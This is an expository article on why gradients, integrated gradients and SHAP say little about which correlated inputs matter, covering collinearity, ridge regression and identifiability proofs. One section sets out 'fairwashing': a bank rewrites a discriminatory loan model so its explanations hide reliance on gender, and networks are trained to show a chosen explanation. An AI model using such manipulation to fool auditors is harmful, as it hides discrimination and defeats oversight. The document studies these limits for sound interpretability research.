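# Why partial derivatives can say little about which of many correlated inputs matter to a nonlinear model

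## What a partial derivative measures, and what changes when inputs move together

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the activity of every gene in a tumour, and returns another number, such as the probability that the photograph shows a camera. In a linear model, each input has a fixed coefficient that describes how the output depends on it. A neural network has no such coefficients, so researchers compute an attribution for each input, which is a number meant to measure how much that input contributed to the model's output.

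The attribution methods that need the least computation differentiate the output with respect to each input and treat a large derivative as a sign of importance. In *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025) describe a common version, which computes an input's derivative at every sample in a dataset and takes the root mean square as its importance. They list traffic crashes, the chemical industry, meteorology and social studies among the fields that use such derivatives. The calculus is sound, but the ranking is harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because a partial derivative describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed, and correlated inputs usually change together.

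### Four attribution methods

Let f be a model with n inputs, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Its gradient is the list of its partial derivatives:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model these rates are the coefficients, but in a nonlinear model they vary from point to point and can be misleading even when there is only one input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1. The input accounts for the whole rise, yet the derivative at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened out, an effect called saturation.

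Gradient times input scales each slope by the size of the input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is exactly the term that the input adds to the output in a linear model, but it is an approximation in a nonlinear model, where it also has the saturation problem.

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an average of slopes:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The method of integrated gradients averages each input's partial derivative along the straight line from a baseline x′, for instance an all-black image, to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by that input's change from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) introduced it in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* after a puzzling result with an image classifier. The network gave one photograph a score of 0.994 for "reflex camera", but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera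 or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.997. Integrated gradients avoid the problem of saturation because the line passes through the steep part of the function. The scores of all inputs sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the single input in the exponential example receives 0.993, as it should.

SHAP is a family of methods that average an input's effect over many subsets of the other inputs:

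φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude input i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. If the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order, the formula gives the average change in the expected output when input i is revealed. It does not specify how to fill in the unknown inputs. Interventional SHAP draws them from reference data without regard to the known inputs, while conditional SHAP draws them from cases that match the known inputs.

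As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, infinitely many sets of scores add up to the right total, because there is one prediction but an unknown score for every input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) give each input ½, while those from the baseline (1, 0) give the first input 0 and the second input 1. Both results are correct, and they compare the same prediction with different starting points.

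### Inputs that move together

Covariance measures whether two inputs move together. It is the product of their deviations from their means, averaged over the data. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Inputs are collinear when some of them are nearly linear combinations of others. The simplest case is a pair with a correlation close to 1.

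Neighbouring pixels are a familiar example of correlated inputs. If one pixel shows bright sky, the pixel beside it probably does too. In the images that *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) analyses, the correlation is highest between adjacent pixels and falls off with distance in almost the same way across the whole picture. Nearby pixels are correlated because they often show the same object. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes Ruderman's model of natural images, which starts from the probability that two pixels a given distance apart belong to the same object.

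Genes that take part in the same process tend to switch on and off together. *Identification of key gene modules and hub genes* sorts 5,000 genes from 121 samples of mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, into modules of highly correlated genes. Six modules contain 4,117 of the genes, and the largest contains 1,606. Employment, output and household spending also tend to rise together in an economic expansion and fall together in a recession. Sarpong and Commey list a customer's age, tenure and account balance as credit-scoring inputs that are often highly correlated.

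When inputs are strongly correlated, some combinations of them hardly vary in the data. These combinations are called low-variance directions. For example, if two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their sum has variance 2 + 2(0.99) = 3.98, but their difference has variance 2 − 2(0.99) = 0.02, so the difference is a low-variance direction. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a combination with weights w has variance wᵀΣw, which is close to zero for low-variance directions. The lymphoma samples are an extreme case. After the mean is subtracted, 121 samples can vary in at most 120 independent directions, so at least 4,880 of the 5,000 independent directions show no variation in the sample.

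Where such constraints are strong, realistic inputs lie on or near a surface, possibly curved, with far fewer dimensions than there are inputs. This surface is called the data manifold, and input combinations or directions of change that do not occur in the data are called off-manifold. A partial derivative describes an off-manifold change, such as one pixel darkening in the middle of a clear sky while its neighbours stay bright. Integrated gradients can move much further from the manifold, since the straight line from a black image to a photograph may run through regions where, as Sarpong and Commey note, the training data do not constrain the gradients. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the model off the manifold, at points such as (1, 0) when x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data.

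### What stays fixed

Calculus courses treat the same difficulty under the heading of dependent variables. Poonen (2013), in *Non-independent variables*, asks for the derivative of f = xy with respect to x at the point (3, 1), when x and y must stay on the line 2x + y = 7. On the line, y = 7 − 2x, so f = 7x − 2x², and the derivative is 7 − 4x, which is −5 at x = 3. The tempting answer, y = 1, comes from holding y constant while x varies, which the line does not allow. The chain rule also gives −5, because y changes by −2 per unit of x and the total is 1 + 3 · (−2).

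The sign has changed because y falls as x rises along the line. If x rises from 3 to 3.1 while y stays at 1, f rises from 3 to 3.1, but that point is off the line. If y instead falls to 0.8, as the line requires, f drops to 2.48.

With more than two inputs, "let the others adjust" is ambiguous. Poonen's next example is f = x + y + x²z on the surface xyz = 6, at (1, 2, 3). If y stays constant and z adjusts, the derivative in x is 4. If z stays constant and y adjusts, it is 5. The ordinary partial derivative, taken without the constraint, is 7. Any derivative that accounts for correlations in the data therefore has to specify how the other inputs change.

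Training data confined to this line can determine how a model changes along it, but not the model's partial derivatives. If every training example lies on 2x + y = 7 and the target is xy, the model xy fits perfectly. So does xy + c(2x + y − 7) for any number c, because 2x + y − 7 is zero on the line. At (3, 1) the partial derivatives of this model are 1 + 2c in x and 3 + c in y. With c = 10 they are 21 and 13, and with c = −½ the derivative in x is zero. Along the line, y falls by 2 for each unit increase in x, so the rate of change is (1 + 2c) − 2(3 + c) = −5 for every c.

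A quantity is identified if every model that fits the data distribution perfectly gives the same value for it. In this example, the derivative along the line is identified but the two partial derivatives are not, and collecting more points from the same line would not help. Real inputs rarely obey an exact equation. If they scatter a little around the line, unlimited data would in principle determine the partial derivatives, but a finite sample gives only imprecise estimates. Statisticians measure this effect in linear models as variance inflation.

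### Three questions that "importance" blurs

Suppose a model predicts a building's heating demand from two thermometers side by side on an outside wall. Their readings always agree, and the model happens to use only the left one, x₁, in the formula f = 20 − x₁. Is the right thermometer important?

A gradient measures how the model responds when one input changes alone, and for the right thermometer that response is zero. This is useful to an engineer, because it means the prediction will not change if the right thermometer breaks. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) calls this kind of response functional relevance and stresses that it depends only on the prediction function, not on any distribution of data. The paper also distinguishes a zero derivative at one point from the stronger condition that the function does not depend on the input at all.

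One may instead want to know how the output varies across realistic inputs. On real days, the prediction falls by one unit for every degree that the right thermometer rises, because the left one rises with it. This change depends on both the model and the joint distribution of the inputs, but the gradient depends only on the model. How the output varies across realistic inputs is often the more natural question in biology. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) argues that where genes act in correlated modules, researchers want to know which genes or groups of genes carry the predictive signal, as well as which gene would improve a prediction that already uses all the others.

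A reader may instead want to know what drives the target in the world. Neither thermometer drives heating demand, since warming one by hand leaves demand unchanged, whereas a cold front raises it. Under Raskutti and colleagues' definition of causal relevance, an input matters if intervening to set it to different values changes the distribution of the target. No derivative of a fitted model can establish that without assumptions about how the data arose. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that importance methods in general give insight into the data-generating process only under certain conditions.

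The two versions of SHAP differ in the same way. Suppose the average temperature is 10 degrees and today's is 4, so the prediction is 16 against an average of 10. Interventional SHAP assigns all 6 units to the left thermometer and none to the right. Conditional SHAP assigns 3 to each, because either reading can be inferred from the other. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that each SHAP value then depends only on its own input, for linear models with Gaussian inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) regard the conditional version as a misconception in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and a different version performed better in each of their two case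 studies, credit risk and biological discovery. Their position is more convincing because the two versions measure different things. The split of 6 and 0 describes the formula, while the split of 3 and 3 describes what can be inferred about the prediction from each reading.

Even careful authors can easily mix up these questions. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) complain that research on interpretation often conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind it. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that their derivative-based analysis concerns the chosen model and not necessarily the data. Yet when derivatives rank latitude and longitude first in their model of California house prices and SHAP ranks them low, they treat a map of actual prices as corroborating the derivatives. The map shows that location matters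 to prices, but not how much a particular network relies on longitude, since other inputs, such as local income, may carry some of the same information.

### When a derivative is uninformative

Here, a partial derivative is "uninformative" if its value is correct for the model but the data do not identify it or it does not answer the question being asked. In the line example, the derivative of 21 is exactly right for the model with c = 10, but it does not describe the relation between x and the target on the line. The zero for the right thermometer is also exact. It is informative to an engineer worried about a broken sensor, but not to someone who wants to know whether the reading tracks the prediction.

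Removing correlated inputs before training can still leave it unclear which of them matter. Pizarroso and colleagues removed such inputs from voice recordings of 42 people with Parkinson's disease. The data held five measures of jitter (instability of pitch) and six of shimmer (instability of loudness), and the measures within each family were highly correlated. Guided by a medical meta-study, they kept one of each, and absolute jitter then came out among the most influential inputs to the trained network. Its derivative cannot show whether absolute jitter itself carries the signal or stands in for the four jitter measures that were dropped.

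Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, listed correlated features among the method's limits from the start. If two features often occur together, they wrote, "the model is free to assign weight to either or both", and the attributions will reflect whichever assignment training produced. They regarded this limit as inherent to the problem and equally applicable to other techniques that attribute a prediction to individual inputs.

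## Why correlated inputs leave the slopes of a linear model undetermined

A linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, has no curvature, so its gradient is the same list of weights at every point. One can therefore calculate exactly how far correlations alone leave the gradient undetermined.

Hoerl and Kennard described this problem in *Ridge Regression* (1970), using the example of engineers who fit linear models to correlated measurements of an industrial process. They wrote that if the weights make no physical sense, the engineer can still use the model as a black box for prediction, but must warn its users "not to take partial derivatives (a useless caution in practice)".

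### What a change in the weights costs

Take two linear models with weights w and w + d. On any case x, their predictions differ by dᵀx. This difference is itself a weighted combination of the inputs, so its variance is

Var(dᵀx) = dᵀΣd

where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the inputs. The same quantity measures the loss of accuracy. Suppose all variables have mean zero and w has the smallest possible mean squared error for a target y. The errors of that model are uncorrelated with every input, since otherwise a small adjustment to one weight would reduce them. When one expands the square for the second model, the cross term therefore vanishes:

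E[(y − (w + d)ᵀx)²] = E[(y − wᵀx)²] + dᵀΣd

Hoerl and Kennard concluded from the finite-sample version of this equation that the more collinear the inputs are, the further one can move from the best-fitting weights without appreciably increasing the error.

The cost of a change depends on its direction. The eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of one another, in the sense of having zero correlation. Each has an eigenvalue λₖ, which is the variance of the data in that direction. In these terms,

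dᵀΣd = λ₁(u₁ᵀd)² + … + λₙ(uₙᵀd)²

Each component of the weight change alters the predictions by a variance equal to its squared length times the variance of the data in that direction, so changes along low-variance directions have little effect. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, call these directions soft modes, after the motions of a physical system that take little energy. One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features of their chemical composition, used to predict the temperature at which each becomes superconducting. The eigenvalues run from 31.5 down to about 0.00005. Moving the weights a distance of 10 along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue would change the predictions by a variance of only 0.005, compared with a variance of 1 for the target.

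When two inputs are strongly correlated, a linear model can have the wrong sign on one weight and still fit almost as well as the true model. Finocchio and Krivobokova (2025), in *On identification in ill-posed linear regression*, consider two inputs of variance 1 with correlation ρ and true weights β₁ and β₂. Replacing both weights with their average adds (1 − ρ)(β₁ − β₂)²/2 to the squared error. If the correlation is 0.99 and the true weights are 3 and −1, a model with weights 1 and 1 has the wrong sign for the second input, but its squared error is only 0.08 higher, or 2% of the 4.06 variance that the true weights produce.

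### Two models of 200 inputs

With hundreds of inputs there are far more such directions. Suppose a model has 200 inputs, each with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.95. Tsao (2018), in *A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity*, calls a model whose inputs are all equally correlated a "uniform model". Such a model is unlikely to occur exactly in practice, but it approximates a group of strongly correlated inputs. Each input can be pictured as a shared signal with variance 0.95 plus a part of its own with variance 0.05.

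The matrix Σ has one eigenvalue of 190.05 and 199 eigenvalues of 0.05. Multiplying Σ by a list of 200 ones gives 1 + 199(0.95) = 190.05 in every position, so the direction in which all inputs rise together has eigenvalue 190.05. If the entries of a list instead add up to zero, the shared signal cancels and multiplying by Σ scales the list by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. There are 199 independent directions of this kind. The eigenvalues add up to 200, the total variance of the inputs.

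The first model gives every input a weight of 0.005, so its output is the average of the inputs, and the variance of that output is 190.05 × 200 × 0.005² = 0.950. In the second model, half of the weights are higher by 0.05 and the rest are lower by 0.05, which makes them 0.055 for 100 inputs and −0.045 for the other 100. Half of the weights have changed sign, and all are about ten times as large in magnitude as before.

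The change d has squared length 200 × 0.05² = 0.5, and its entries add up to zero, so

dᵀΣd = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

The difference between the two models' predictions has a variance of 0.025, or a standard deviation of 0.16, while the predictions have a standard deviation of almost 1. Because d is perpendicular to the original weights, the second model's output has variance 0.950 + 0.025 = 0.975, and the correlation between the two outputs is √(0.950/0.975) = 0.987. Adding 0.05 to all 200 weights would be a change of the same length as d, but the resulting difference in predictions would have a variance of 95, which is 3,801 times as large.

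Someone who reads these gradients as importance would report 200 equally helpful inputs for the first model. For the second, they would report 100 inputs that raise the prediction and 100 that lower it. If the first model had generated the target, with added noise of variance 1, its mean squared error would be 1 and the second model's would be 1.025. If the second model had generated the target, the two errors would be swapped.

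### Variance inflation

In practice, analysts estimate weights from a sample by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest squared error on that sample. When the inputs have variance 1, the variance of an estimated weight is approximately

Var(ŵᵢ) = (σ²/N) · 1/(1 − Rᵢ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the target, N is the number of cases, and Rᵢ² is the share of input i's variance that a linear regression on all the other inputs can predict. The last factor is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It equals 1 when input i is uncorrelated with the other inputs, and it grows without limit as Rᵢ² approaches 1.

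The VIF of an input is also the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, when all inputs have variance 1. In the 200-input example all inputs have the same VIF, so it equals the average of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues:

VIF = (199/0.05 + 1/190.05)/200 ≈ 19.9

Standard errors grow by the square root of this, or about 4.5 times. The corresponding Rᵢ² is 0.950.

The second model is an ordinary outcome of least squares. Suppose every true weight is 0.005 and the noise has variance 1. With about 8,000 cases, the standard error of each estimated weight is √(19.9/8,000), or 0.05, which is ten times the weight itself. A typical fit would then have weights about as large as the second model's. Around 46% of them would be negative, and the expected loss of accuracy would again be 0.025. Reducing the standard error to half the true weight would take about 3.2 million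 cases, compared with 160,000 if the inputs were uncorrelated. The average of the 200 weights is much easier to estimate, and Tsao shows that its precision improves as the correlation rises.

A weight can be large even when the data barely determine it. In Sharma and colleagues' superconductor data, a weighted mean of the atomic radius has one of the largest weights of all 81 features. Its VIF is about 10,000, so the other features predict it almost perfectly.

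### Exact and near collinearity

Under exact collinearity, at least one eigenvalue of Σ is zero. This happens, for example, when a dataset contains income, spending and saving, and income is defined as the sum of the other two. Adding 5 to the weight on income and subtracting 5 from each of the other two weights then leaves every prediction unchanged, so the separate weights are not identified, however many households one surveys. Some combinations of the weights are still identified. Tsao gives the example of a group of inputs that are copies of one another, where least squares can estimate the sum of their weights but not how that sum divides among them.

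A sample can also be exactly collinear when the population is not. Whenever there are more inputs than cases, as with the 5,000 genes in the 121 lymphoma samples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. More patients would add directions in which the genes vary, but no number of households would separate income from spending plus saving.

Near collinearity makes slope estimates less precise. Finocchio and Krivobokova point out that their two weights are identified at every correlation below 1. More data therefore helps, but slowly, because standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size. If an input has a VIF of 19.9, it takes 19.9 times as many cases to estimate its slope as precisely as it would without the correlations.

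van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, measured this in simulations. They gave one of six inputs a true weight of 2, varied its VIF from 1 to 50 and the sample size from 100 to 100,000, and generated 1,000 datasets for each combination. At a VIF of 50, the average absolute error in the weight was 0.99 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 100,000. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time throughout, so the standard errors gave fair warning. A gradient comes without standard errors and gives no such warning.

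Van der Lubbe and colleagues reject the common practice of treating collinearity as a problem once the VIF passes a fixed threshold, such as 4 or 10, whatever the sample size. They note that even extreme VIFs may hardly matter in large studies. This holds in their simulations, where the weight is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8. But when hundreds of inputs share a signal, each weight may be tiny, and even a large sample may not be enough to estimate it. In the 200-input example, the standard error would still be nine times the size of the weight with 10,000 cases.

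They also warn against deleting inputs just to lower the VIF, since a remaining input's weight may then include the effect of those removed. In the example, a regression on any one of the 200 inputs alone would give that input a VIF of 1, the lowest possible, but a weight of 0.95, which is 190 times its true weight.

More data can also stabilize the weights without making them easy to interpret. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly fitted the superconductor data using samples of 810 materials and samples of 16,200. The larger samples greatly reduced the variation between fits, and predictions were about as accurate on new materials as on the training data. Yet the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass still received weights of opposite signs, even though they are highly correlated with each other and their correlations with the target have the same sign.

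The algebra of two inputs explains how this happens. If the inputs have correlation r with each other and correlations R₁ and R₂ with the target, and all variables have variance 1, the best weights are

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂)/(1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁)/(1 − r²)

With r = 0.99, R₁ = 0.50 and R₂ = 0.48, the best weights are 1.25 and −0.75. The gap of 0.02 between R₁ and R₂ becomes a gap of 2 between the weights, because the formula divides it by 1 − r = 0.01. Two equal weights of 0.246 would explain 24.1% of the target's variance, compared with 26.1% for the best pair.

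Sharma and colleagues regard such opposite signs as physically inconsistent, which may be too strict. The mean of a set of unequal masses always exceeds their geometric mean, and the gap tends to widen as the masses spread out, so opposite weights could reflect a real effect of spread. But the weights would then describe what happens when one mean changes while the other stays fixed, which doesn't tell a physicist whether heavier atoms raise the critical temperature.

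### How ridge regression chooses

When many sets of weights fit almost equally well, one way to get a single stable answer is to prefer small weights. Ridge regression, the method that Hoerl and Kennard proposed, minimises

E[(y − wᵀx)²] + α(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = (Σ + αI)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix and c lists the covariance of each input with the target. Compared with least squares, ridge multiplies the component of the weights along each eigenvector by λₖ/(λₖ + α). This factor is close to 1 where the data vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary.

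Ridge regression gives near-duplicates roughly equal weights because equal sharing minimises the sum of squares. Suppose the weights of two identical inputs must add up to 1. The pair (3, −2) has a sum of squares of 13, the pair (1, 0) has 1, and the pair (½, ½) has ½. All three give the same predictions and differ only in their penalty. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that identical inputs receive identical ridge weights and that the method pulls the weights of correlated inputs towards each other.

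Because of this sharing, an analyst who sees near-equal positive weights cannot infer that the inputs contribute equally, as the two models of 200 inputs show. If the first model generated the target, ridge regression with α = 1 and exact knowledge of the covariances would give every input a weight of 0.005, almost exactly the true value. If the second model generated it, the true weights would be 0.055 and −0.045, but ridge would return 0.0074 and 0.0026. Every weight would be positive, although half the true ones are negative, and the squared error would rise by only 0.023.

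The penalty amounts to an assumption about the weights. In the Bayesian reading that Hastie describes, ridge gives the average of the plausible weights if each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The appropriate α is then the noise variance divided by the product of that distribution's variance and the number of cases. If the noise has variance 1 and the weights typically lie within 0.05 of zero, the appropriate α is 1 for 400 cases and 0.05 for 8,000. Even with α = 0.05, ridge would halve the contrast between the two groups of inputs. The assumption's effect eventually becomes negligible as cases are added, but it shrinks slowly in low-variance directions.

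Even equal sharing depends on the units. Suppose a dataset contains the same length twice, once in centimetres and once in millimetres. The millimetre values are ten times as large, so they can produce the same effect with a weight one tenth the size, which incurs a smaller penalty. With a weak penalty, ridge attributes 99% of the effect to the millimetre column. Analysts usually avoid this by rescaling all inputs to variance 1, but that scaling is also a choice.

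Schaeffer, Chueh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, demonstrate the effect of scale with 201 correlated inputs. They simulated 50 noisy curves, each a parabola multiplied by a random number, and used the 201 points along each curve as inputs. The target was the average of the points, so the true weights were all equal. Ridge regression gave weights that followed the shape of the parabola, because points higher on the curve vary more. Without noise, the last weight would be nine times the first. A different penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring weights, recovered the equal weights almost exactly because neighbouring weights happened to be equal. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, one could not tell from the data alone whether equal or parabolic weights had produced the target.

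Choosing α by predictive accuracy does not remove the arbitrariness. Sharma and colleagues found that the pattern of ridge weights can change drastically with α while accuracy barely changes. As α grows very large, the weights become proportional to c, which equals the least-squares weights multiplied by Σ.

Ridge still has an advantage over least squares. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always brings the estimated weights closer to the true ones on average. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 cases and 54 inputs, the least-squares weights were far from the true ones, and a well-chosen penalty brought them much closer. The penalty helps by suppressing noise in low-variance directions, but it also shrinks any signal there. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) notes that there is no logical reason why a target cannot depend on such directions.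 In its example, one of the strongest predictors was a combination of inputs whose standard deviation was less than a tenth of that of the most variable combination. Ridge weights are also more stable from one sample to the next, but part of that stability comes from applying the same penalty each time, so it is weak evidence that the weights are correct.

Training can impose a penalty of this kind even when nobody adds one explicitly. Neural networks are often trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the remaining units learn to compensate. Hastie shows that applying dropout to the inputs of a linear model is, on average, equivalent to ridge regression when the inputs have the same variance.

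## Proofs that neural networks can predict alike and have different gradients

In a linear model, the weights can change along any direction in which the data do not vary, and every prediction stays the same. A neural network has no less freedom, even though it has to fit a curved function. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that if the data lie on a manifold with few dimensions, then for any classifier there is another that gives the same output on every realistic input and has almost any gradient one chooses.

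### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a classifier g has n inputs and bounded derivatives. Suppose also that all the data, including the test data, lie on a smooth surface S with m dimensions, where m is much smaller than n. Let h be the gradient one would like g to have, which may vary smoothly from point to point. Then a second classifier g̃ exists such that, at every point x of S,

g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/n) Σᵢ (∂g̃/∂xᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ≤ m/n

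The two classifiers have the same training, validation and test error. The bound applies after rescaling both gradients so that no component exceeds ½ in size. For 784-pixel greyscale images of clothes, Anders and colleagues set m to 30, which makes the bound about 0.04. They proved the same result for gradient times input.

The proof adds a function that is zero on the data. Near any point of S, one can choose coordinates z₁, …, zₙ so that the first m run along the surface and the others measure distance away from it. In these coordinates, let

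g̃ = g(z₁, …, zₘ, 0, …, 0) + Σⱼ vⱼ(z₁, …, zₘ) · zⱼ

where j runs from m + 1 to n. On the surface every zⱼ is zero, so the sum vanishes and the two classifiers agree. But the derivative of g̃ with respect to zⱼ is vⱼ, which can be any smooth function. The models xy + c(2x + y − 7), which all equal xy on the line 2x + y = 7, follow the same recipe.

A curved surface may need many overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates. The proof blends the local functions using smooth weights that add up to 1. Because the local functions all have the same value on S, blending them does not change the gradient there. The blended function has the derivatives of g along the surface and the chosen derivatives across it. Errors arise only in the m directions along the surface. Each direction adds at most 1 to the sum of squares, so the sum is at most m, which gives the bound m/n.

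The bound guarantees less than it seems to, because those m directions can matter a great deal. Take 200 identical inputs, so that m = 1, and a model that gives each a weight of 0.035. Suppose the target is a weight of −0.035 for each. Any model with the same predictions has weights with the same total, so the closest it can come to the target is the original set of weights, with every sign wrong. Yet the mean squared error is only 0.005, or 1/200. One can therefore choose the gradient freely only in directions perpendicular to the data.

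The theorem is also about functions in general, so it does not guarantee that a particular network can represent g̃, let alone that ordinary training would produce it.

### A loan model and the number 42

Anders and colleagues illustrate the result with a bank that discriminates against women. Its model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs are gender (1 for men, −1 for women), with a weight of 0.9, and income, with a weight of 0.1. To hide the discrimination, the bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equal 0.4 times income. It adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the weighted sum. That term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the total size of the weights falls from 90% to 0.06%.

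The disguise fools only someone who looks at relative importance. The weight on gender is still 0.9, because in this example gender varies independently of the two financial inputs, so the data determine its weight. To remove that weight, the bank would need an input that duplicates gender, such as the title "Mr" or "Ms". It could then move the whole 0.9 to the title and show a derivative of zero for gender.

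No formula describes the manifold for images, so Anders and colleagues trained the second network to match both the original network's outputs and a target explanation in the shape of the number 42. They did this for handwritten digits, clothes and the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. On test images, the manipulated explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. When they manipulated the plain gradient, accuracy fell from 94.72% to 94.58% on clothes and from 92.47% to 91.77% on CIFAR-10. The predictions were thus nearly the same, with the small differences one would expect when training replaces the exact construction.

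A simpler way to change a classifier's gradients does not require a manifold. A classifier usually computes one raw score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same arbitrary function of the inputs to every raw score therefore changes the scores' gradients arbitrarily but leaves the probabilities the same everywhere, on and off the manifold. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this method to make an image classifier's raw scores depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer. Differentiating the probabilities, or the difference between two scores, solves this problem but does not help against the construction of Anders and colleagues, which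 applies to any smooth output.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, wanted to find models that solve a task using different features, so they trained several networks together and penalised them unless their gradients were perpendicular. They noticed that the networks could avoid the penalty without differing in any useful way, by changing their gradients only in directions that point off the manifold. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two thermometers that always agree, the models 20 − x₁ and 20 − x₂ have perpendicular gradients but identical predictions. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty on the part of each gradient that points off the manifold. With both penalties, three models gave the same answers to most questions about a set of photographs while relying on different parts of the images.

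### Should the first input score zero?

If many gradients are compatible with the same predictions, it is tempting to pick one of them as correct. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) does so in a small example. A quantity has the value x₁ at one time and x₂ = k x₁ at the next, and two models forecast its third value:

f₁ = b x₂ and f₃ = b x₂ + c(x₂ − k x₁)

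The models agree on all the data because the data satisfy x₂ = k x₁, which makes the bracket zero. The derivative with respect to x₁ is zero for f₁ but −ck for f₃. The paper tests four gradient methods: plain gradient size, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, and a variant of integrated gradients for time series. All four give x₁ a score of 0 under f₁. Under f₃, the first two give 0.25 and the other two give 0.20, although the paper's expected score is 0.

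The argument rests on two conditions. First, models that agree on the data should receive the same attributions, which the gradient methods clearly violate. Second, an input should score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. Here x₁ should score zero because x₂ determines its value.

But the second condition applies equally to x₂. Given x₁, the value of x₂ is also certain, so x₂ should score zero too, which leaves neither input to explain why the forecasts vary. This symmetry is not obvious from the formula for f₁. Because x₂ = k x₁ on the line, f₁ is equal there to the model bk x₁, which ignores x₂ and is f₃ with c = −b.

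| Model | Derivative in x₁ | Derivative in x₂ | Change when x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| b x₂ | 0 | b | bk |
| b x₂ + c(x₂ − k x₁) | −ck | b + c | bk |
| bk x₁ | bk | 0 | bk |

The first condition requires all three models to receive the same attributions. If x₁ must score zero under the first model, it must also score zero under the third, where it is the only input. The expected zero thus comes from how someone wrote the formula. The data identify only the last column, not this zero or −ck.

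A direct effect of x₁ can be separated from an effect through x₂ only if x₂ sometimes departs from k x₁. Without such departures, the zero isn't justified by x₁ coming first in time and appearing to act through x₂. The paper's other example adds noise that makes x₂ depart from k x₁, and there the gradient methods do well, giving x₁ a score of 0 under f₁ and of 0.40 to 0.50 under f₁ + c x₁. FIT and WinIT, which replace an input with values drawn to be consistent with the rest of the series, avoid the false score under f₃ but also give x₁ a score of 0 under f₁ + c x₁, which does use x₁.

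### What training leaves in unused directions

The data do not determine the components of the gradient across the manifold. Anders and colleagues describe these components as "essentially chosen at random". For gradient descent, the standard training method, we can work out where the randomness comes from.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model with squared error, each step is

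w ← w + η · E[(y − wᵀx) x]

where η is the step size and the average runs over the training data. Every step is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, no step can change the component of w along u, and it keeps its starting value for ever.

In the time-series example, let b = 1 and k = 0.5, so that the correct forecast is 0.5 x₁. Gradient descent that starts from weights (0, 0) ends at (0.4, 0.2), since it can only move along the direction (1, 0.5). Starting from (−0.4, 0.8), it ends at (0, 1), which is f₁. Starting from (0.4, −0.8), it ends at (0.8, −0.6). All three starting points forecast zero for every case in the data, and all three final models forecast perfectly, so the starting weights alone determine whether x₂ appears to raise or lower the forecast.

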